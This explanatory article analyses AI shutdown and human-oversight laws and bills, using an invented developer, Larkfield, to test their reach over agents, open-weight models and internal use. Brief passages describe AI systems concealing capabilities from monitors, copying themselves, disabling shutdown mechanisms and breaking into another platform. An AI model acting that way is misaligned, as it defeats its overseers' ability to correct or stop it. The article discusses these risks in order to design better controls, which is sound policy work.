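# Laws requiring human control of AI: how far they reach agents, open-weight models and concealed activity

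## Human control in AI law and the hosted model it assumes

Laws on human control of AI specify who must be able to supervise, correct or stop an AI system, and who may order it stopped. The European Union adopted the first major statute with such duties in 2024. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, California's governor has vetoed a stricter bill, and members of Congress have introduced three bills on stopping or suspending such models. Most of these laws and bills were written for an arrangement in which a large company trains a model, runs it on servers it controls and sells access to it. Whether a law covers a system often depends on how far the system departs from this arrangement.

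### A company that sells access to its model

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has a model called Heron, a program that takes in text, images or sound and computes an output. Larkfield develops Heron's behaviour by running huge amounts of data through the program on specialised chips and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. The learned numbers, called weights, are stored in ordinary computer files. A copy works as well as the original, so anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model.

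Running a trained model is called inference. When a customer sends Heron a question, Larkfield's chips use the model's weights to calculate an answer. The customer receives the answer but never the weights, which makes Heron a hosted model. Larkfield is Heron's developer because it trained the model, and its operator because it runs the model.

One of Larkfield's customers, a freight broker, wants Heron to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The broker writes software that gives Heron a goal, such as moving forty pallets from Leeds to Rotterdam by Friday, and connects it to the broker's email and booking accounts. Heron outputs a step, such as requesting a carrier's price. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and Heron outputs the next one. This loop can run for hundreds of steps with little human input. The model and software together make an agent. The broker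 operates the agent, Larkfield operates the model inside it, and the booking is made in a carrier's system that neither of them runs.

Each of those steps passes through Larkfield's servers with a credential that identifies the broker's account. Larkfield can therefore log inputs and outputs and search the logs for misuse. It can throttle the account by answering fewer requests per minute, or suspend it. It can also switch off a particular ability, replace Heron with an earlier version, or withdraw Heron from every customer at once. After a withdrawal, the broker's software keeps running on the broker's computers but receives no further steps, and any bookings the agent has already made remain in place. Anthropic, a real developer, suspended two models for all users in June 2026 because it could not check nationalities fast enough to apply new US export controls, according to Roll Call's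 *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Now suppose Larkfield publishes the weights, making Heron an open-weight model. A university downloads the files and runs them on its own machines. Larkfield cannot see or log the university's requests, and it has no account to suspend or traffic to slow. It can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep running. If it attached a licence to the files, it can sue for a breach, but only if it finds out about the breach and can identify the culprit. The university can also train Heron further and remove the refusals Larkfield built in, creating a derivative model that Larkfield may never learn about. Larkfield would have just as little control over a stolen copy of the files.

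The university now has all the powers Larkfield used to have, but only over its own copy. The same is true of everyone else who downloaded the model, so nobody can stop all the copies together. California's advisers concede in their November 2026 report on AI safety that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *California Moves to Seize the AI Off Switch from Companies*.

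### Three legal forms of control

A law can place control with a person who watches a system at work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The supplier must design the system so that a person can follow what it does, disregard its output and halt it. The operator, or "deployer", must assign a competent person to oversee it. If an employer used Heron to rank job applicants, the overseer might be someone in its personnel department, who could reject a ranking or stop the tool but could not control Heron anywhere else. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such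 as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities.

Other texts require the developer to have a shutdown capability, meaning the technical means to stop its model or cut off access to it. California's SB 1047 would have required this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Two years later he ordered state agencies to recommend ways of requiring a "kill switch", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The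 department would also have to consider milder steps, such as throttling, disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to an earlier version. These measures match, almost item for item, what Larkfield can do from its own servers.

Under the AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana, the companies would decide whether to use the shutdown capability, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could spread to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into drug prescription analysis. The answer depends on who bears the duty. A clinic that uses Heron would need no switch of its own if the duty fell on Larkfield alone, but Paul's concern would be reasonable if it fell on everyone who builds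 Heron into a product.

The remaining form is the emergency order, a government's instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down a model at once. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue one after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". California's advisers recommend a similar power for state officials. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would step in when a company refuses to contain its own system, and that developers of large systems would have to show in advance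 that they can shut them down. The EU has a similar but slower power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusal.

An order to stop an AI system does little if the company never built a way to stop it. If there is no order, a company that can stop its system weighs the danger against its own lost revenue. This is the case for combining stop orders with a requirement to build the means to obey them, as the Kill Switch Act and the California recommendations do.

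The three existing state laws contain neither. They require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, publish the document and report serious incidents. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law has applied since January 2026 and allows 15 days for a report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so companies must plan for loss of control. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework and forbids material misstatements about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. If a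 developer promises a shutdown procedure in its framework, auditors could therefore check whether it keeps that promise. But the developer decides whether to make that promise, and the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act base their case on this gap. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) argues that developers are not currently required to keep a working ability to intervene.

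### The main texts and their status

The table is current as of 5 December 2026. Its information on the two House bills comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Its information on California's recommendations comes from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

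| Text | Status | Form of control | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law, applying in stages; oversight duties start 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Person overseeing a system in use; Commission power over general-purpose models | Legal 500 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer's shutdown capability | Jefferson Public Radio |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | None of the three: published frameworks, incident reports | The Paypers |
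| New York RAISE Act | Law, signed 19 December 2025, final version 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | None of the three: published frameworks, incident reports | Mondaq |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, signed 6 July 2026; two duties start 1 January 2027, the rest 1 January 2028 | None of the three: frameworks, reports, yearly audits | National Law Review |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced July 2026; under revision | Government power to suspend or restrict development | Lau and colleagues |
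| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026; in the House Homeland Security Committee | Shutdown capability and emergency order | Broadband Breakfast |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate bill; attempt to fast-track it blocked 16 September 2026 | Shutdown capability, used at the company's discretion | A News |
| California recommendations, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" | Published 16 November 2026; not binding | Shutdown capability and emergency order | UA.News |

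The Illinois law's yearly disclosure statements and ban on false statements begin at the start of 2027. Its frameworks, audits and incident reports follow a year later, though some accounts give the earlier date for the whole law.

None of the three federal bills has become law in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the session ends, and as the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus he will have more say over the agenda in January. Chip exports are a more likely subject for legislation in December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*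 (2026) singled them out in mid-November, and Lau and colleagues describe a push from both parties to write export limits into the annual defence bill. Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the state laws in the table do. One of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws and displace only weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast found no matching bill text at the end of November. In California, the recommendations give officials no new power until the legislature acts, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December.

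### What the texts assume

Four assumptions recur in these texts: one company is responsible for the system, that company controls the servers, the system is a product on sale, and somebody notices when it misbehaves. Not every text makes all four assumptions.

Larkfield's question-and-answer service fits the idea of a single responsible company well. New York's law puts its duties on whoever trained the model, and the Kill Switch Act puts its duties on a company that both runs the technology and offers it to others. Larkfield does all three for this service. The freight agent fits the idea badly. Larkfield can cut off the model but may not know what the agent is for. The broker knows what it is for and holds the passwords but has no control over Heron beyond its own account, and the carrier sees only bookings.

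The measures in the Kill Switch Act (stopping inference, terminating access and suspending an account) require control of the servers. Larkfield can do none of these to the university's copy. The drafters saw this problem but left it to a later rule. When the department updates the definitions of who and what the law covers, the bill tells it to consider how a company makes its weights available.

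The Kill Switch Act would cover a company only if it offers the technology to third parties and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This coverage test assumes that the company sells its AI. A model that Larkfield's staff run internally, perhaps before any release, can fail both conditions. Yet the breach that prompted the bill, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, began in an internal test that involved an unreleased model. New York's law goes further, requiring large developers to send the state recurring summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

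Every report and every emergency order depends on somebody noticing a triggering incident, an event that the law defines as grounds for one. The Kill Switch Act gives the company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. One such incident is a model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. If the concealment works, the company is unaware of it and the 15 days never begin. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. The bill's concealment clause covers only hiding by the technology itself, so it would not apply if Larkfield kept a model's abilities from the regulator or the broker disguised what its agent was doing.

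## Defining what control must consist of

A law that requires control has to specify what someone must be able to do, to which copies of a system, and how fast. Drafters have worded these requirements very differently. For a hosted model such as Heron, the wording determines what evidence Larkfield would have to show an inspector, and how Larkfield could comply on paper and still fail to stop Heron in an emergency.

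### Article 14 and the person at the screen

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be designed so that its overseer can understand what it can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Because the 2026 amendments postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, no supplier has yet had to prove that it meets them.

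Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on Heron and sells it to an employer. The firm could show an inspector a screen that explains each applicant's rank, a control that changes the rank, and a button that ends the run. The employer could add the overseer's training record. They could show all of this even if the overseer is one tired person approving 300 rankings an hour. Article 14 requires the ability to override but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

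Experiments suggest that people who can overrule an AI system often don't. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants for 16 occupations, some of them with advice from a simulated AI that preferred one racial group. Participants with no AI, or with an unbiased one, chose applicants from each group at equal rates. Participants with a biased AI chose its preferred group up to 90% of the time, although they were free to ignore its advice.

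Article 14 tries to deal with this by requiring that overseers can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may not be enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who saw the original suggestions. Since the first group's other three suggestions were sound, the drop in scores on the three flawed cases was probably about twice the 12-point gap between the averages.

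The effort of correcting a mistake also affects oversight. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in a labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. An employer that requires its overseer to justify every override in writing may discourage overrides in the same way.

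These studies cover single judgments about finished outputs. Following an agent through hundreds of steps is a different and probably harder job. The misled doctors still earned most of the available marks, so the results don't make overseers useless, but they are a good reason to write a performance measure into the duty. The employer could plant known errors among the real rankings, record how many the overseer catches, and lighten the workload if the overseer misses too many. The law could also require that rejecting an output take no more effort than approving it.

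### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred developers from beginning to train a covered model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown", in the words of the California Legislature's digest. A later summary by a California State Assembly committee lists the shutdown capability alongside written safety protocols, risk assessments and outside audits.

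The bill defined a full shutdown as ceasing to train the model, run it, or run its derivatives. The last two requirements applied only to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Larkfield would therefore have had to stop Heron on its own servers, along with any customised versions it ran there for customers, but not the copy the university had downloaded. Before shutting down a model, the developer also had to consider whether losing it might disrupt critical infrastructure, and its safety protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown.

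For a hosted model, a timed shutdown drill would be good evidence of compliance. Larkfield would need a complete list of the places where Heron runs, including training clusters, customer servers and its researchers' machines. It would then stop Heron in all of them and record how long that took. The list is the weak point, because a drill can succeed on every listed server and still miss an old copy that a research team left running.

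A company could also use the word "controlled" to narrow its duty. Suppose Larkfield licenses Heron to a cloud company, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. Larkfield could argue that it does not control those copies, even if they serve half of Heron's users. A drafter could close this gap by counting every copy that the developer runs, rents capacity for or licenses to others, and by requiring licences to include a right to have the model stopped. "Promptly" also needs a specific time limit, since an hour may be quick for a billing fault but far too slow for an agent that is breaking into a network.

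Newsom's main objection to the bill was that it covered all large models whatever their risk, whereas he wanted to focus on risky models of any size, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that he called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, and notes critics' fears that it would stifle innovation and harm open-source AI. Because his main objection was about which models to cover, the veto is weak evidence that a shutdown duty is unworkable, and in 2026 his own advisers recommended one.

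### Four capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill in a House committee, divides control into four actions that a covered company would have to "maintain a technical capability" to take. The table applies each of them to Heron.

| Required capability | What Larkfield would do | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Halt Heron's computation on its chips | Training of Heron's successor |
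| Terminate user access | Cancel customers' credentials | Larkfield's internal use of Heron |
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Block the freight broker, or block all requests that resemble a network break-in | Other use, including a second account that Larkfield has not linked to the broker |
| Shut down | Undefined in the bill | Depends on the definition |

It is useful to separate the four abilities because one can fail while another works. For example, Larkfield might cut off every customer within a minute while hundreds of its own staff's agents keep working. Suspending a pattern of use is the hardest of the four because Larkfield has to recognise the pattern before blocking it. Either the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security could identify an account or pattern as a risk. The grounds include breaches of the law or of the company's terms of service, as well as the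 more serious incidents the bill lists.

Without a definition, the meaning of "shut down" is unclear. The first capability already covers stopping inference, so the fourth presumably adds something, which might be ending training, removing the weights from the servers or disconnecting the hardware. It can hardly mean deleting the weights, at least under an emergency order, because the US House of Representatives text requires a company that receives one to preserve the weights and the records of the system's activity. Larkfield could still reasonably claim that shutting Heron down means only stopping its inference. SB 1047 avoided this uncertainty by naming training in its definition.

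The bill's milder measures, which range from throttling to reverting to an earlier version, would be matched to the severity and immediacy of a risk. When the department writes its rule, it must "consider" requiring these measures and whether they might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it need not adopt any of them.

That would be a loss, because a company with only one drastic control may hesitate to use it. Suppose Heron starts misusing its ability to run computer code while hospitals are using it to summarise patients' notes. If Larkfield can disable code alone, the hospitals are unaffected. If it can only stop Heron entirely, it has to weigh the misuse against the disruption to the hospitals and may wait too long. In June 2026, Anthropic, lacking a finer control, suspended two models for all users.

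Falling back on an earlier version also takes preparation. Larkfield has to keep the old version ready to run, with enough chips to serve the customers who will be moved to it. It also has to check that the old version lacks the fault, because two versions of Heron that share most of their training data may well share a dangerous behavior. A rule that requires a fallback should therefore require evidence that the fallback works and lacks the fault.

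### Proving that the switch works

The bill does not require a routine test of whether Larkfield has the four capabilities. It provides for an audit after a company confirms that it has obeyed an emergency order, which is late to discover that the controls are faulty. Before then, the department could open an investigation or subpoena documents, and it might write drills into its rule, but the bill does not require it to do any of these. Without a drill, the evidence that Larkfield has the capabilities would likely be diagrams, a written procedure and the names of the staff on call.

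The timetable makes this worse. The department would have 90 days from enactment to issue the rule and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies could be under the duty for three months before they had any official guidance on how to meet it.

The bill would also forgive a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for small faults and removes one reason to hide them. But a company that never tests its controls will not discover their defects. Larkfield could learn during an emergency that its shutdown does not work, repair it three weeks later, and argue that it had committed no violation. A better clause would allow the 30 days only for defects found in a scheduled test.

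A shutdown drill can appear to succeed while parts of the system keep running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single red button, because a company can turn off individual servers but powerful systems run across many computers. Larkfield might connect its stop command to the service that customers use but not to the jobs waiting in a queue. A test would reveal this only if someone checked whether computation had stopped on every machine.

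The other difficulty is that a model may interfere with its own shutdown. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, models have already been caught trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. A drill in which Heron does nothing to prevent its shutdown shows only that Larkfield can stop a model that doesn't resist. To show more, Larkfield has to send the stop command through hardware, accounts and passwords that Heron cannot reach. If Larkfield uses Heron agents to maintain its servers, as a company with a good coding model might, it has to deliberately keep these separate from the systems the agents can access.

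### Senator Kennedy's bill and the objection to it

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, the Senate bill that Paul blocked in September 2026, would leave the company in charge of the switch. Kennedy said that the bill "doesn't put government in charge in any way", according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). RedState replied that it still sounded like the federal government telling a company how to make its products. Both descriptions are fair, because the government would require the switch but let the company decide when to use it.

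Larkfield could comply with such a duty by showing that Heron has a working stop command, then leave the command unused while Heron caused harm, because it disagreed about the danger or did not want to lose a week's revenue. Kennedy spoke of being able to shut a system down "immediately, as soon as you discover" that it is becoming independent, but a company that never looks for the signs will not discover this. A duty of this kind therefore needs to make the company at least state in writing when a shutdown is required and who has the authority to order one, as SB 1047 would have required for its safety protocols.

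Paul objected to both the procedure and the reach of the bill. He thought it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, RedState reports, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay, according to Anews. The New York Sun reports that Kennedy considers the bill imperfect but necessary.

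The bill's description of the systems it covers would determine whether it reaches medical and search software, as Paul feared. Kennedy said in the Senate that the bill would apply to anyone who sells "an advanced AI model" in the United States, but in an interview the day before, he said it would apply to a product with "the potential to turn into an independent species".

The second description is much narrower because it covers only AI with the potential to become an independent species. A program that checks prescriptions against a table of known drug interactions has no such potential, and neither does ordinary software for ranking web pages, so Paul's objection fails for both. But nobody can measure this potential. Each company would judge its own product, and a company confident that its product lacked the potential would conclude that it had no duty.

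The first description is easier to apply, but it doesn't settle who bears the duty when a medical software firm builds a prescription checker on Heron. Selling a model could mean selling Heron itself, which only Larkfield does, or selling any product that contains Heron. The Kill Switch Act has a similar problem because its definition of a covered company includes one that operates "a system that incorporates" the technology, although few medical firms would meet the bill's revenue condition.

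A sentence stating that the duty falls on the developer, and that a firm does not acquire it by building another company's model into its product, could answer Paul's question about who has to build a switch. It would not protect the doctor from the consequences when a switch is used. When Larkfield stops Heron, the prescription checker stops in every clinic that uses it, and a search engine that runs on Heron would lose its answers at the same time. The best remedy is a fallback to a backup system or an earlier version, which the Kill Switch Act leaves optional. To meet the medical objection, a drafter should make the fallback compulsory wherever a stop could endanger patients.

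### California's tested containment protocols

The California recommendations of November 2026 differ from the other texts mainly in requiring outside verification. They would have companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Al Bayan's article, which gives the most detail, companies would prepare these protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, and independent technical bodies would test them periodically.

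Including the cloud providers helps close the gap in SB 1047, since a provider can cut off machines that the developer only rents. Naming training and agents also goes beyond the four capabilities in the Kill Switch Act. But disabling an agent that the freight broker runs on its own computers would be harder than the wording suggests, because Larkfield controls only the agent's model.

The tests would look for ways a shutdown might fail. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and supports the plan, lists three that companies would have to test: the model resists, the model copies its weights elsewhere, or outsiders get into the shutdown controls. An ordinary drill omits these. An evaluator could give Heron a task that a shutdown would interrupt, along with the tools its agents normally have, and see whether it tampers with the stop command. Another team could try to take over the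 controls from outside, since a switch that stops Heron for every customer would attract extortionists.

The company would have to prove that it complied. According to Wiblin, evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and if a company could not prove compliance, a court could make that proof a condition of further development. UA.News reports that the evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings. Larkfield's evidence would be a recent test report from someone it does not control.

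Such a report can still be worth little if the evaluator depends on the company for its next contract. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The advisers suggest that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Assignment would relieve the pressure most, since auditors would gain nothing from being lenient. The governor has already signed two bills that provide part of this system. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. But Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth.

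The protocols would also take some time to come into effect. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. If the legislature passed a law by simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has endorsed the shutdown power and independent verification.

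Whoever drafts the California bill will have to decide what the evaluators test and when. A test on a spare copy of Heron is cheap and safe but leaves out the connections and forgotten jobs that make a real shutdown difficult. A test on the whole live service would reveal them but cut off every customer. A sensible compromise is to stop Heron completely in one region, on a date the evaluator chooses, after moving hospitals and other critical users to a fallback. The law could set a limit in minutes for ending all training and inference there, and require the evaluator to check the machines directly to confirm that nothing is still running. Larkfield would have to repeat the test whenever it released a major new version or changed how its servers work, because an earlier pass would be weak evidence that the changed system could be shut down.

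## Deciding which systems and companies are covered

A law requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability applies only to those that meet its coverage test. Most tests set one condition for the model, to cover systems that could do great harm, and another for the company, to exempt firms that could not afford to comply. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, said that tying coverage to research spending limits the bill to a handful of companies and exempts start-ups, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Such conditions could also address Rand Paul's objection to the reach of a shutdown mandate. But the thresholds in current laws and bills differ widely, and some exclude systems as capable as those they cover.

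### The tests side by side

The usual measure of a model's size is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. The numbers are so large that laws give them as powers of ten. 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or ten times 10²⁵.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Condition on the model | Condition on the company |
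|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Operates the system, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for the basic duties; two higher tiers set by revenue and spending |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for the basic duties; revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year for the heavier ones |
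| EU AI Act | Law, in force for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously. These figures come from the July text, and Lori Trahan's revised bill could change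 them.

The government's power to suspend or restrict a model under the FRONTIER Act applies to developers in every tier, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company with no revenue could therefore receive an emergency order. The Kill Switch Act limits emergency orders to companies that meet its $500 million condition.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

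### What $100 million of computing buys

The Kill Switch Act uses dollars where the other texts use operations, so comparing them requires a conversion. Suppose that one AI chip rents for $2 an hour and carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. These are round figures for illustration, and a chip's advertised speed is higher because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. At that price, $100 million rents 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Multiplying by the chip's useful speed gives 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rental price halves, the same money buys twice as many operations.

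| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.00 | 50 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $1.44 | 69 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | 100 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

On these assumptions, the Kill Switch Act covers smaller models than the FRONTIER Act or SB 53 when chips rent for more than $1.44 an hour. Below that price, it misses some of the models they cover. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is lower than all three at any price in the table, and that much computing costs about $14 million at $2 an hour.

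Suppose Larkfield trained Heron with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that computing is worth $167 million, which puts Heron above the Kill Switch Act's threshold, but at $1 an hour the same computing is worth $83 million, which puts Heron below it. The bill uses the "prevailing market price" but doesn't specify whether that means the price when Larkfield trained Heron or the price today. If the price fell from $2 to $1 after training, using the price at the time of training would keep Heron covered, but an identical model that a rival trained two years later at the lower price would not be covered.

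The bill leaves the Secretary of Homeland Security to set the price and decide which chip to use. If a newer chip rents for $4 an hour but works four times as fast as the $2 chip, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations on it, twice as many as on the older one. The definition is right, however, to use the market value of the computing rather than what the developer actually paid, because a company then can't avoid coverage by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

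A threshold in dollars can keep smaller companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. He attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His warning is plausible if the threshold never changes. If chips cost one-eighth as much as in the $2 example, 10²⁵ operations would cost $1.7 million, which many start-ups could afford.

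A dollar threshold avoids this because it allows more computing as prices fall, but it therefore exempts larger models over time. Better training methods worsen the problem by getting more ability out of the same number of operations. Which of these errors is worse depends on the duty. Yearly audits could cripple a start-up, so a dollar threshold may suit an audit duty. But a start-up that runs its own model on a few rented servers can build a way to stop it fairly cheaply, so a fixed number of operations is the better threshold for a shutdown duty, provided that someone can revise it.

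### Four companies under the Kill Switch Act

Suppose it is 2028, both House bills became law in January 2027, and their definitions have not changed. Larkfield has three invented competitors. The table values their computing at $2 per chip-hour.

| Company and model | Computing | Service to outsiders | Revenue in 2027 | Kill Switch Act in 2028 | FRONTIER Act, any tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
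| Larkfield, Heron | $167 million | Paid, hosted | $2 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Brightwater, Kestrel | $400 million | Paid, hosted, from March 2028 | None | Not covered | Covered |
| Pellworth, Finch | $5 million | Paid, hosted | $900 million | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Wexcombe Trust, Dunlin | $150 million | Free, hosted | None | Not covered | Covered |

Larkfield meets every condition in the Kill Switch Act, though it would escape if it kept Heron for its own staff.

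Brightwater's Kestrel took more than twice as much computing as Heron, and it might be the most capable model on the market. But Brightwater earned nothing from it in 2027, so it has no duty to be able to stop Kestrel in 2028, however much it earns that year. The duty starts on 1 January 2029 at the earliest. A release late in the year could make the gap longer. If Brightwater had released Kestrel in October 2028 and earned $450 million by December, it would have no duty in 2029 either, even if it earned $5 billion that year. The duty would start in January 2030, 15 months after the release.

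This is a serious flaw, because a developer knows least about how a new model behaves in use in the first months after its release. The FRONTIER Act closes most of the gap by recalculating revenue and spending on the first day of every month. Suppose Brightwater has spent $1.5 billion on AI development since 2025 and earns $60 million from Kestrel in March 2028. It becomes a large developer on 1 April and must publish its safety framework within 90 days.

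Pellworth made Finch by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. It sent Heron millions of questions and trained Finch on the answers. A distilled model can come close to the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. Pellworth's own computing came to only $5 million, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so Finch falls below every threshold in the first table.

Finch might still be covered by the Kill Switch Act, which applies to a system "developed utilizing" more than $100 million of computing power. A regulator could argue that Finch's development also used the computing that produced Heron, since Finch could not exist without Heron's answers. Pellworth would reply that the words refer only to computing the developer itself uses, which is the more natural reading. The argument for covering Finch is weaker under the FRONTIER Act. That act adds together the original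 training run and any later training the developer applies to the model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. But Finch is a new model with its own weights, and the definition does not mention the computing used to produce a model's training data.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group on AI policy, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that a law can spare a company repeated paperwork for similar models, but that rules against particular risks may have to cover distilled models too. A shutdown duty belongs with the rules against particular risks, because shutting down Heron does not shut down Finch.

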